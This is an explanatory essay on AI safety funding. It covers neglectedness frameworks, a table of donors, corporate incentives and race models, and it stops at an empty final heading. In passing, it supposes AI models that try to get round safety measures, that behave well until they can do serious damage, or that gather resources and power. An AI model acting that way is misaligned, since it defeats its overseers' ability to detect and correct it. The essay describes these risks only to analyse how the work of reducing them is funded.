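# Does AI safety already get enough priority, and should donations go to it or elsewhere?

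## What would it mean for AI safety to get enough priority?

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harms include misuse, such as using a model to help make a pathogen, and loss of human control over systems that pursue unintended goals. Much of the field focuses on catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills or permanently disempowers a very large share of humanity. The field began with a few researchers and donors, and it now has paid staff in AI companies, government institutes, universities and nonprofits. Informed people disagree sharply about whether that is enough and whether donors should give more.

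AI safety work takes several forms. Technical researchers look for ways to build or contain AI systems so that they do no serious harm. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, works on safety measures meant to hold even if a model tries to get round them. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, often before release, with tools such as Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks from Stanford University. Policy researchers study questions such as how governments could enforce limits on AI through the computer chips it runs on. Advocates take proposals to the public and to legislators. Training programmes bring new people into the field. BlueDot Impact has trained more than 4,500 people, and MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors.

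Companies, governments and donors pay for AI safety work. AI companies employ people to test and secure their own models, and governments fund bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Donors support much of the nonprofit work, usually through grantmakers, the people or organisations that investigate projects and decide which to fund. The largest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly directs the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It expects to give about $1 billion to the field in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The roles of these funders overlap. The UK institute now hosts research of the kind that donors first paid Redwood to do, and Anthropic, an AI company, gave $20 million to a group that lobbies for safety legislation.

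### The two positions

People who think AI safety is underfunded argue that AI systems are gaining dangerous abilities faster than anyone is learning to control them, that competing companies will not close this gap without outside help, and that spending on the problem is small relative to the stakes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes efforts to reduce the risks as "profoundly underfunded" and estimates that philanthropic spending on climate change in 2023 was about 20 times that on AI safety and security in 2024. Coefficient Giving has made grants in the field for a decade and advises other donors on where to give, so it knows the field but also has an interest in attracting more donors to it.

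People who think AI safety already gets enough priority have more varied views, and few of them accept every part of the case. The full case is that catastrophe from AI is improbable or far enough off to deal with later, that companies lose customers and invite lawsuits when their products go wrong, and that governments have begun to pay attention. It also includes the claim that grantmakers have more money than they can find projects for, while cheap and well-tested ways of saving lives lack funding. A milder version is about attention more than money. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious, but objects that "Artificial General Intelligence", roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, gets "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need urgent governance.

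### Three questions that people run together

A field can need far more money than it gets and still be unable to spend additional money quickly. Two statements from Coefficient Giving about AI safety are therefore compatible, though they may seem to conflict. In October 2025 it called for more funders. Seven months later, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser wrote on behalf of its AI teams that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, and that without one more grantmaker, millions of dollars would usually sit in an account for another year.

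In the ordinary sense, a problem is underfunded if society as a whole spends less on it than the costs and benefits justify. Money waiting in an account is relevant to a different question, the value of the marginal dollar, which is the next dollar given on top of everything that others will give anyway. How the field divides its money is a third question, since a sufficient total can go to the wrong kinds of work. *If you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a post addressed to donors, points out that Redwood Research received a $36.6 million grant, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, spent $310,000 on lobbying in all of 2025. These figures measure different things, but the gap is wide enough to show why someone might think that AI safety has plenty of money overall while advocacy has too little.

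An invented example shows the difference between the three. Suppose two coastal towns, Ashport and Brayport, each face a flood that would do $500 million of damage and that a $50 million sea wall would prevent. Ashport has spent only $5 million, which is far too little, but its marginal dollar does little good for now. The only firm that can lay the foundations has no free crew until next year, so a donor's $1 million would sit in the bank and protect nobody this winter. Brayport has spent the full $50 million, which is about the right total, but its council put all of it into concrete and left out a $20,000 motor for the floodgate, without which the sea would come through. Brayport's marginal dollar is extremely valuable because the council divided the budget badly, and a donor who bought the motor would save the town.

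If a society spends the right amount on AI safety and divides it well, the last dollar it spends will still produce about a dollar of benefit. A donor can accept this and give elsewhere, because a dollar there buys ten dollars of benefit.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University, made the same distinction in a 2016 talk, *Effective altruism as mining for gold*. Absolute priority is how much the world should spend on an area in total, and marginal priority is how valuable extra spending is, given what others already spend. He pictured two gold fields, one with a little gold near the surface and the other with a great deal deeper down. The first miner should go to the small field and the next ten to the large one, so which field has priority depends on how many miners are already at work. Cotton-Barratt thought absolute priority was often the right notion for discussing what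 society should do, and marginal priority the right one for individuals and small groups. Much of the disagreement over AI safety comes from people using one notion to answer a question about the other.

Comparisons with other fields also don't easily show whether AI safety gets enough in total. In a 2023 discussion of the question *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, Jackson Wagner replied that he would expect at least something like the global campaigns against climate change or the US military-industrial complex. Neither his comparison nor Coefficient Giving's factor of 20 settles much by itself. Climate change might deserve twenty times as much money as AI safety, the same amount, or less, depending on the size of each risk and how spending affects it.

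### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors and advisers in this area usually compare problems with a framework of three factors. Coefficient Giving first created it, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, developed a quantitative version with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from the quantity a donor wants to know, the expected good done per extra unit of resources, and splits it up because nobody can estimate it directly. The essay *Against neglectedness* writes out the units, which give:

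good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first bracket is importance, or scale, which measures how much better the world would be for each percentage point of the problem solved. The second is tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability and estimates by asking what share of the remaining problem would be solved by doubling the effort. The third is neglectedness, which is one divided by the resources already devoted to the problem. The percentages cancel, so the equation is true of any problem. Cotton-Barratt called this step "mathematically trivial" and defended it by arguing that the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

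As a made-up example, suppose a disease takes 10 million years of healthy life from the world's population, so that solving 1 percent of the problem would save 100,000 years. Suppose also that doubling the resources spent on it would solve 1 percent of the problem, or about 0.01 percent for each 1 percent increase in resources. If the world spends $100 million a year on the disease, a 1 percent increase costs $1 million and saves 1,000 years of healthy life, at $1,000 per year of life. If the world already spent $1 billion and nothing else changed, the 1 percent increase would cost $10 million, or $10,000 per year of life.

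That tenfold loss depends on holding tractability fixed, which assumes that each doubling of funding solves the same share of the problem. Each further dollar then achieves less than the one before, a pattern called diminishing returns. If every $1 million instead solved 0.01 percent of the disease regardless of past spending, a 1 percent increase in a $1 billion budget would be $10 million and would solve 0.1 percent. Tractability would be ten times higher and neglectedness ten times lower, so a year of life would still cost $1,000. Past spending is useful evidence for a donor only because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt illustrated this by calling the first book on superintelligence "a pretty big deal" next to the 101st.

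So neglectedness matters only to the extent that returns diminish. 80,000 Hours thinks they usually do, most likely logarithmically, which is the fixed-share pattern in the first version of the example. *Against neglectedness* disputes 80,000 Hours' definitions of solvability and neglectedness and argues that it overrates neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt preferred the word "uncrowdedness" because some people take "neglected" to mean that a problem should get more resources, which is already a judgment about whether the total is adequate.

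80,000 Hours scores problems on several factors, with every two points representing a tenfold difference. A problem that attracts $100 million a year gets 6 for neglectedness, and one that attracts $1 billion gets 4. Coefficient Giving's expected grants alone would now put AI safety at roughly 4. For comparison, 80,000 Hours cites about $300 billion a year for global health and under $100 million for efforts against factory farming. It considers a total score difference of 3 points or fewer a close call, so a tenfold difference in funding isn't enough on its own to decide between two problems.

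### Room for more funding and displacement

The framework describes whole problems, but donors give to particular organisations. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, mainly in global health, therefore considers an organisation's room for more funding: what it would do with additional money, rather than what it did with past money. Its standard example is Smile Train, a surgery charity that GiveWell judged to be short of skilled surgeons but not of funds for its core programme. Haiti after the 2010 earthquake was a real case like Ashport. GiveWell found dire need there, but many of the worst obstacles to relief were logistical and did not depend on how much money was available.

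An organisation may also be able to use more money and still not get it. When Muehlhauser said that money was waiting for grantmakers to allocate it, a commenter replied that he could name five AI safety groups that could each make good use of another $10 million. Muehlhauser gave several reasons why groups that Coefficient Giving rates highly can have funding gaps: some want a wider range of donors, some are waiting for staff to review them, and some could do good with more money but not enough to clear the funding bar, the lowest expected good per dollar at which a grantmaker will still make a grant. The last reason matters to small donors because a project below one funder's bar may still do much more good per dollar than the alternatives they are considering.

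Displacement further complicates the calculation. It happens when a gift pays for something that another funder would have paid for, which frees that funder's money for other uses. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) calls this "funging", from "fungibility". For a preventive malaria medicine programme, GiveWell estimated the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would step in if it did not at 20 percent in one place and 65 percent in Togo. It valued the Global Fund's alternative spending at about 14 percent of the programme's worth. If that value applies to both funders, a dollar does roughly 83 percent of the good it appears to do in the first place and 44 percent in Togo. Gifts can also attract money from other funders. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funds from any single source, so a dollar from someone else can bring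 in about a dollar from its main donor.

### What "enough already" can rest on

Any one of four premises can support the view that AI safety gets enough priority, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the other three.

One premise is that the risk is low. In Justified Posteriors' *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Seb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, discussed why alignment, the effort to make AI systems' aims match people's, has gone better than expected. If that continues, the problem becomes less important, which lowers both the ideal total funding and the value of the next dollar. A related premise is that, whatever the risk, nobody can do much about it yet. The *List of arguments against working on AI safety* includes the claim that the work is unproductive until there are advanced systems to test safety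 techniques on. That claim is much less plausible now that evaluators test such systems before release.

Another premise is that companies and governments will do the necessary safety work without donors, which could be true even if the risk is very large. After the Japanese earthquake and tsunami of 2011, GiveWell concluded that the relief effort had no room for more funding, because the government could afford the best response possible. 80,000 Hours advises donors to check whether markets, governments or other people trying to do good will solve a problem anyway, and warns that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons. With AI, it is hard to decide which work to count. An engineer who stops a chatbot from leaking customers' data is doing ordinary commercial work, but some of what she learns may help to control stronger systems. Whether AI safety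 looks crowded or small depends on how much of this work is included. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, and lowers a problem's solvability score if people working on it indirectly have already tried the promising approaches.

A person may instead think that AI safety already has plenty of money. That is a claim about how much an extra dollar would help, and even if true, it doesn't show that society spends enough. It can also stop being true quickly, when grantmakers hire or new organisations appear. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving reports that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. If so, the field is short of people to fund, and the work still isn't being done.

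The remaining premise is that the money would do more good elsewhere. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Michael Dickens put 90 percent credence on animal welfare being more neglected than existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). He still went on to assess AI policy organisations for his own donation, so he did not treat neglectedness as decisive. The *List of arguments* observes that this premise has to grant AI safety some importance, or it becomes one of the other objections. It is also the only one of the four premises that can't be established by studying AI safety alone, because it requires comparing the best available gift in AI safety with the best available gift to something else, in units the donor accepts for both.

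## How much money goes to AI safety now, and from whom?

Nobody keeps an official account of AI safety funding. People estimate the total by adding up funders' announcements and public lists of grants, but they define AI safety differently, so their totals can differ by hundreds of millions of dollars. Still, funding has grown so fast that the increase shows up however they count.

The whole AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017. Estimates for 2020 ranged from $10 million to $50 million. In 2022 Coefficient Giving gave about $73 million to AI safety. The FTX Future Fund, which drew its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August of that year. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund closed, and many recipients had to pay back what they had received since mid-August.

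Most of the growth since then has come from Coefficient Giving. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and supporting them) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

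A few very large grants explain much of the increase. The biggest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving will lead alignment research. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks how fast AI is developing. The three total nearly $300 million. Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly mainly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because it wants organisations to grow before a possible wave of new donations reaches them.

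### The main donors

Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, keeps the most detailed list of the other funders. The table shows the figures from its *AI safety funder bulletin* as of 1 November 2026, with a note on what kind of figure each 2026 entry is.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Its own forecast |
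| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target in hiring materials, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Plan for the end of the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected size of its first round |
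| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Grants so far, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10m | Yearly share of a €50m pledge |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donations so far, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Money left by the fund it replaced |
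| **Sum of the rows** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** | |

Coefficient Giving makes up 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total. The field therefore depends less on one funder than before, though Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, has also begun to give through other funders in the table. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute only the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In its main 2026 round, Tallinn is giving about $34 million and Moskovitz about $29 million, on the advice of twelve part-time recommenders. Both men also contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026 and uses a similar process.

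Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced systems. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and spends it mainly on work in Europe and Asia, including China. It refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. The GTR fund draws on a pledge by the German investor Jan Beckers and backs individuals and new organisations.

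The funders also vary widely in scale. BlueDot Impact's rapid grants average about $3,000, so the $160 million for Resolution would pay for more than 50,000 of them. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which looks for urgent gaps, has roughly one full-time employee to handle an expected $40 million.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large part of OpenAI, is much richer than the other funders, and its contribution to AI safety is the hardest to determine. Its holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. Nearly all of that went to 208 community nonprofits, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), so Manifund counts none of it as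 AI safety funding for 2025.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within the year. By December it had approved grant commitments of that size and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* (2026). Much of this money is for purposes other than AI safety. The foundation announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and another $50 million for 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). It has also set aside $250 million to help workers and economies adjust to AI, according to The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*.

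That sum happens to equal Manifund's estimate of the foundation's AI safety giving, but the two figures refer to different money. Manifund started from the foundation's statement in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience". This programme includes research on the safety of models, but also protection for young users and preparation for natural pandemics. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the $130 million was for AI safety in the sense used here. Even if all of it was, it would be less than 0.1% of the foundation's holdings.

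### Why the sums are not true totals

The table counts some money twice. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, it had about $3.7 million left and sent around $2 million of this through Lightcone Commons. That $2 million appears in both the row for its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and the row for Lightcone Commons. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave about $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, and Coefficient Giving helps fund BlueDot Impact. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is a joint call with Macroscopic for about $10 million of work, and either or both funders may include that money in their own figures.

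These overlaps are small compared with the total. If every dollar BlueDot grants came from Coefficient Giving and both partners counted the full joint call, about $26 million would be counted twice. Coefficient Giving may also count the roughly $34 million that Moskovitz has put into the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, which would bring the overlap to $60 million, or about 3 percent of the 2026 sum. Adding the funding that recipients announce would cause more double counting. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders, so much of that $30 million is already in the table.

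Targets are a bigger problem. Longview's $200 million is more than three times what it directed to AI safety in 2025, and the only later guidance from Longview is that it expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger". Astralis said in August that it had "mobilized" over $60 million, which need not mean that it had granted it. A more cautious count would use the following figures:

- $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation
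- $60 million for Astralis
- 2025 levels for Longview and Macroscopic
- $25 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, the estimate in Manifund's own grants database

The 2026 sum would then fall from $1.85 billion to about $1.47 billion. It would still depend on Coefficient Giving reaching its forecast.

Forecasts can also be too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round, but it recommended $63 million.

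Commitments can also cover several years of spending. Epoch AI's $68 million works out at about $23 million a year, and Redwood's grant at $35 million or more. If a funder commits $1 billion in 2026, much of the work it pays for may happen in 2027 and 2028. When commitments are steady from year to year, spending from earlier grants makes up the difference, but when they triple in a year, organisations spend much less that year than funders commit.

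Several rows include money for other causes. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million, of which roughly $29 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and the rest to causes including forecasting, fertility and longevity. The AI figure could be anywhere from $28 million to $31 million, depending on how one counts organisations that do several kinds of work. If AI gets the same share in 2026, it will receive about $55 million of the fund's $64 million. Macroscopic's upper limit of $100 million also covers animal welfare.

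The same question of boundaries explains why the table lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving for 2025, while Coefficient Giving's own account gives $351 million. Manifund added together two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, $324 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The $351 million covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and Coefficient Giving does not mention its AI policy grants. Yet this figure is higher than the $324 million on the public list for the entire AI fund, so that list must be incomplete. It omits the grant to Resolution, for instance. The $409 million therefore probably includes some grants unrelated to AI and omits some AI grants. Using $351 million instead would make the 2025 total $508 million.

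Coefficient Giving also invests in companies that work on AI and biosecurity. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its AI policy funding independent of any financial interest in those companies.

Some donors are missing altogether. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, granted about $7 million in 2025. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports five grants worth just over $1 million. Political money is harder to trace. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculates from public filings that Public First Action, the lobbying group that received $20 million from Anthropic, has passed at least $5.5 million from other, anonymous donors to campaign groups. The law does not require Public First Action to name these donors.

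Despite these caveats, funding is growing. Combined giving by the eight funders with figures above zero for both years rises from $566 million to $1.44 billion, about two and a half times as much. With the more cautious figures for 2026, it still roughly doubles. Manifund's database has recorded about $3.5 billion of AI safety funding since 2007, and the total expected for 2026 alone is about half that.

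### Governments and companies

Public money is hard to separate from private money. The best-known government fund for alignment research is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs. In February 2026 it had over £27 million and awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of this. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so the table already counts some of the money. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The institute pays separately for its own staff and its testing of models.

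The nearest American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has an operating budget of about $15 million. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to do all its tasks under the government's AI Action Plan for preparing the country for advanced AI. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution would cover the center's current budget for more than ten years.

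American science agencies spend much more on AI, but they do not show how much of it concerns safety. The National Science Foundation (NSF) lists $636 million in AI funding for 2024 and a request for $655 million for 2026, with no separate line for safety. A large part of this could count towards the total if safety includes all research that might make AI more reliable, but very little might count if it includes only work on catastrophic risk. NSF also runs AI Forge with DARPA, the US military's research agency, which gives university teams one-year awards of about $1.5 million to study how to understand and control AI systems.

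Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, pledged in October 2026 to provide British safety and security researchers with computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years. That is $50 million a year, but it may be worth less to a research group than the same amount in cash, which the group could also spend on staff.

The largest unknown is what AI companies spend on the safety of their own models. The leading companies do not publish a total, so outsiders have to estimate it. One estimate for 2023 covered Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company called Conjecture. It multiplied a guess at the number of safety researchers at each company by a typical salary, then doubled the result to allow for offices, benefits and computing. This gave about $32 million a year, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is now three years old and was probably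 too low even then, because the doubling was based on nonprofits' costs, and large companies are likely to use far more computing power in their safety research.

Even with a better head count, the total would depend on what counts as AI safety. In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion for a cyberdefence programme, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *OpenAI commits $1B to AI cyberdefense program for frontline defenders*. If protecting computer systems from AI-assisted attacks counts as AI safety, this pledge alone is as large as Coefficient Giving's forecast for the year, but most of it should be left out if the programme is a way of selling security products.

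Private companies' safety spending could easily exceed what donors give. OpenAI is on track to burn through $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. If the company spent the equivalent of 1 percent of that on safety, it would be spending $450 million, more than any donor in the table except Coefficient Giving. No public evidence shows whether the true share is 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, so any estimate of society's total spending on AI safety has to include a guess at this number.

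### Compared with spending on AI itself

Donations to AI safety are tiny compared with investment in AI. As of their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly to expand their AI infrastructure, according to the Financial Times. If donors give the full $1.85 billion, that will be about $1 for every $390 the four companies planned to spend.

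Donors have too little money to match the companies' spending on chips, and they struggle to compete on researchers' salaries. Coefficient Giving has therefore begun to encourage the organisations it supports to ask for larger computing budgets and higher pay. But almost no nonprofit could afford a research plan that needs as much computing power as a leading company uses to train its models.

The ratio is much weaker evidence that AI safety gets too little. A town that builds $1 billion worth of houses doesn't need to spend any fixed share of that on fire safety. It should hire another fire inspector if the fires he would prevent cost more than his salary, and the price of the houses matters only because it affects how much a fire would destroy. It is also odd to compare capital spending with research, since most capital spending buys buildings and equipment that will serve paying customers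 for years, while a safety group spends mainly on staff. And the ratio leaves out whatever the companies themselves spend on safety.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The same $1.85 billion is about 4 percent of OpenAI's cash burn. It is also unclear whether AI safety is catching up or falling behind. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, and donations rose from about 0.14 percent of their capital spending to 0.26 percent in a year, but the gap in dollars widened by more than $300 billion over the same period.

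Another reason not to read too much into the ratio is that its two sides are connected. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next large increase in safety funding to AI companies' share offerings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. If the value of AI companies collapsed, investment and donations could fall together, and the ratio might hardly change even as safety organisations lost much of their income.

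## Would companies and governments make AI safe enough without donations?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much they spend on safety. Donors could still leave the work to them if the companies' own interests led them to spend enough, and governments might deal with whatever the companies missed. Economic theory gives reasons both to expect this and to doubt it, and the events of 2026 offer a partial test.

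### Why companies might pay for safety themselves

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in September 2026 that AI companies can regulate themselves, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," Zuckerberg wrote (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One that deletes files its owner told it to keep is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, and the company that fixes the fault first will win customers. Zuckerberg also pointed out that companies face liability when their systems cause harm (reported in Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He gave the example of Meta, which delayed its Muse model for several months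 to work on safety and security and did not ask its rivals to wait.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, took a similar view. He said companies should pause when they notice that a product isn't safe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He regards safety as an engineering problem and expects market pressure to hold companies to account, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Both men run companies that profit from fast development, but much of the appeal of their argument is that it doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions.

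In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave another version of the argument. He predicted that the public, the press and governments would not let a company release a system that many experts thought might destroy humanity. A company that couldn't show its system was safe would be unable to sell it. He wrote in a footnote that even a 50 percent chance of such resistance would make alignment "incredibly commercially valuable". But he thought companies were far from solving alignment and should invest much more in it, even if all they wanted was to win. His argument is therefore about what a far-sighted company would do, and real companies may not plan that far ahead.

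Some safety methods have already become standard because they make products better. Nearly all the leading developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* argues that they do so because competition requires it, whether or not they care about alignment. The essay compares alignment to solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. But it also credits deliberate research and public policy with much of that fall, so the solar market needed years of outside help before it could sustain itself.

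Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds a mathematical model in which a developer sells access to a language model to several competing firms. If a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money, so it will pay more for a safer model. The developer can therefore profit from safety even if nobody blames it for accidents. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits, but the developer may spend too little because it collects only part of the benefit of its safety work. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the paper supports Zuckerberg's argument only for ordinary failures such as toxic answers and bad advice.

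### What a company leaves out of its sums

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. *Adam Smith meets AI doomers* describes externalities as a critical gap between profit and the good of society. An example with invented risks shows how large this gap could be for AI.

Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The expected loss to society is $1 trillion. Suppose also that the company that built the system is worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment in September 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, 2026). Its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is 1 percent of $1.4 trillion, or $14 billion. A $50 billion safety programme that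 removed the risk would therefore save society $20 for every dollar spent, but save the shareholders only 28 cents.

For society, the programme is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.05 percent, but shareholders gain from it only if the chance is above about 3.6 percent. If the risk is between those two figures, a company that cares only about profit will turn down a programme that would benefit society.

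Courts can't fix this by ordering the company to pay for all the harm it does, because it doesn't have the money. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls this the judgment-proof problem and cites the legal scholar Steven Shavell, who explained that people who can't pay for all the damage they might cause will disregard any liability beyond their assets. The problem goes away for smaller harms. If the accident would cost $500 billion and the company would have to pay all of it, a 1 percent chance of it is an expected loss of $5 billion for both society and the company. So Zuckerberg's point about liability is good for harms that a company could survive paying for, but gets weaker as the harm grows beyond that.

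The example is unfair to companies in some ways. It counts only their shareholders' wealth, but their managers and engineers would suffer in a catastrophe too. It also leaves out the commercial value of safety. If the $50 billion programme brought in $40 billion of extra profit because customers and governments trusted the product more, the company would gain $54 billion in total and would willingly pay for it. Aschenbrenner is in effect arguing that this extra profit will be large.

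Without donations, companies and governments may do some of the necessary safety work but not the rest. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* separates work that pays for itself from work that costs more than the less safe alternative. A company that cares only about how a model behaves in familiar conditions has no need to look for hidden behaviour that appears in other conditions. A system that gathers resources and power might even earn more in the short term. Customers can reward only the behaviour they see, so a model that behaved well until it had the chance to do serious damage would sell just as well as a safe one.

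Competition also makes delay expensive. Suppose the safety programme delays the company's next model by six months, and rivals take customers worth a tenth of the company's value in that time. The company loses $140 billion, ten times its expected loss from the catastrophe.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between AI companies. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company wipes out what all of them stand to gain, and a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. In the main version, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If a common rule set the share of computing power that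 all three used for this research, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down, but not to the same pace.

The size of these effects depends on numbers that Gan presents as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research. The model therefore can't show that companies race this hard, but it does show that shared risk isn't enough to explain such a race. At that speed, another month of delay would cut the total hazard over the whole period by 0.083. Companies that were impatient and ignored the harm to each other, but had no prize to win, would accept the delay for a cut of only 0.0075, so if companies still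 refuse to wait, the prize must be the reason.

People behave similarly in the laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game in which players chose between safe and unsafe development. Players responded to their opponent's last choice, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. The players had no boards, lawyers or worried employees to restrain them, so the experiment is better evidence that falling behind makes people less careful than of how large the effect would be in an AI company.

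If a company publishes a method for controlling powerful AI systems, its rivals benefit without paying for the research. But if it keeps the method secret to stay ahead, its rivals' systems remain dangerous. Aschenbrenner wondered whether valuable alignment techniques would become trade secrets for this reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that there may be some profit motive for safety, but suggests that companies should work together on safety research. This would spread the cost among the companies that benefit, if they could agree on how to share it.

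### What the companies did in 2026

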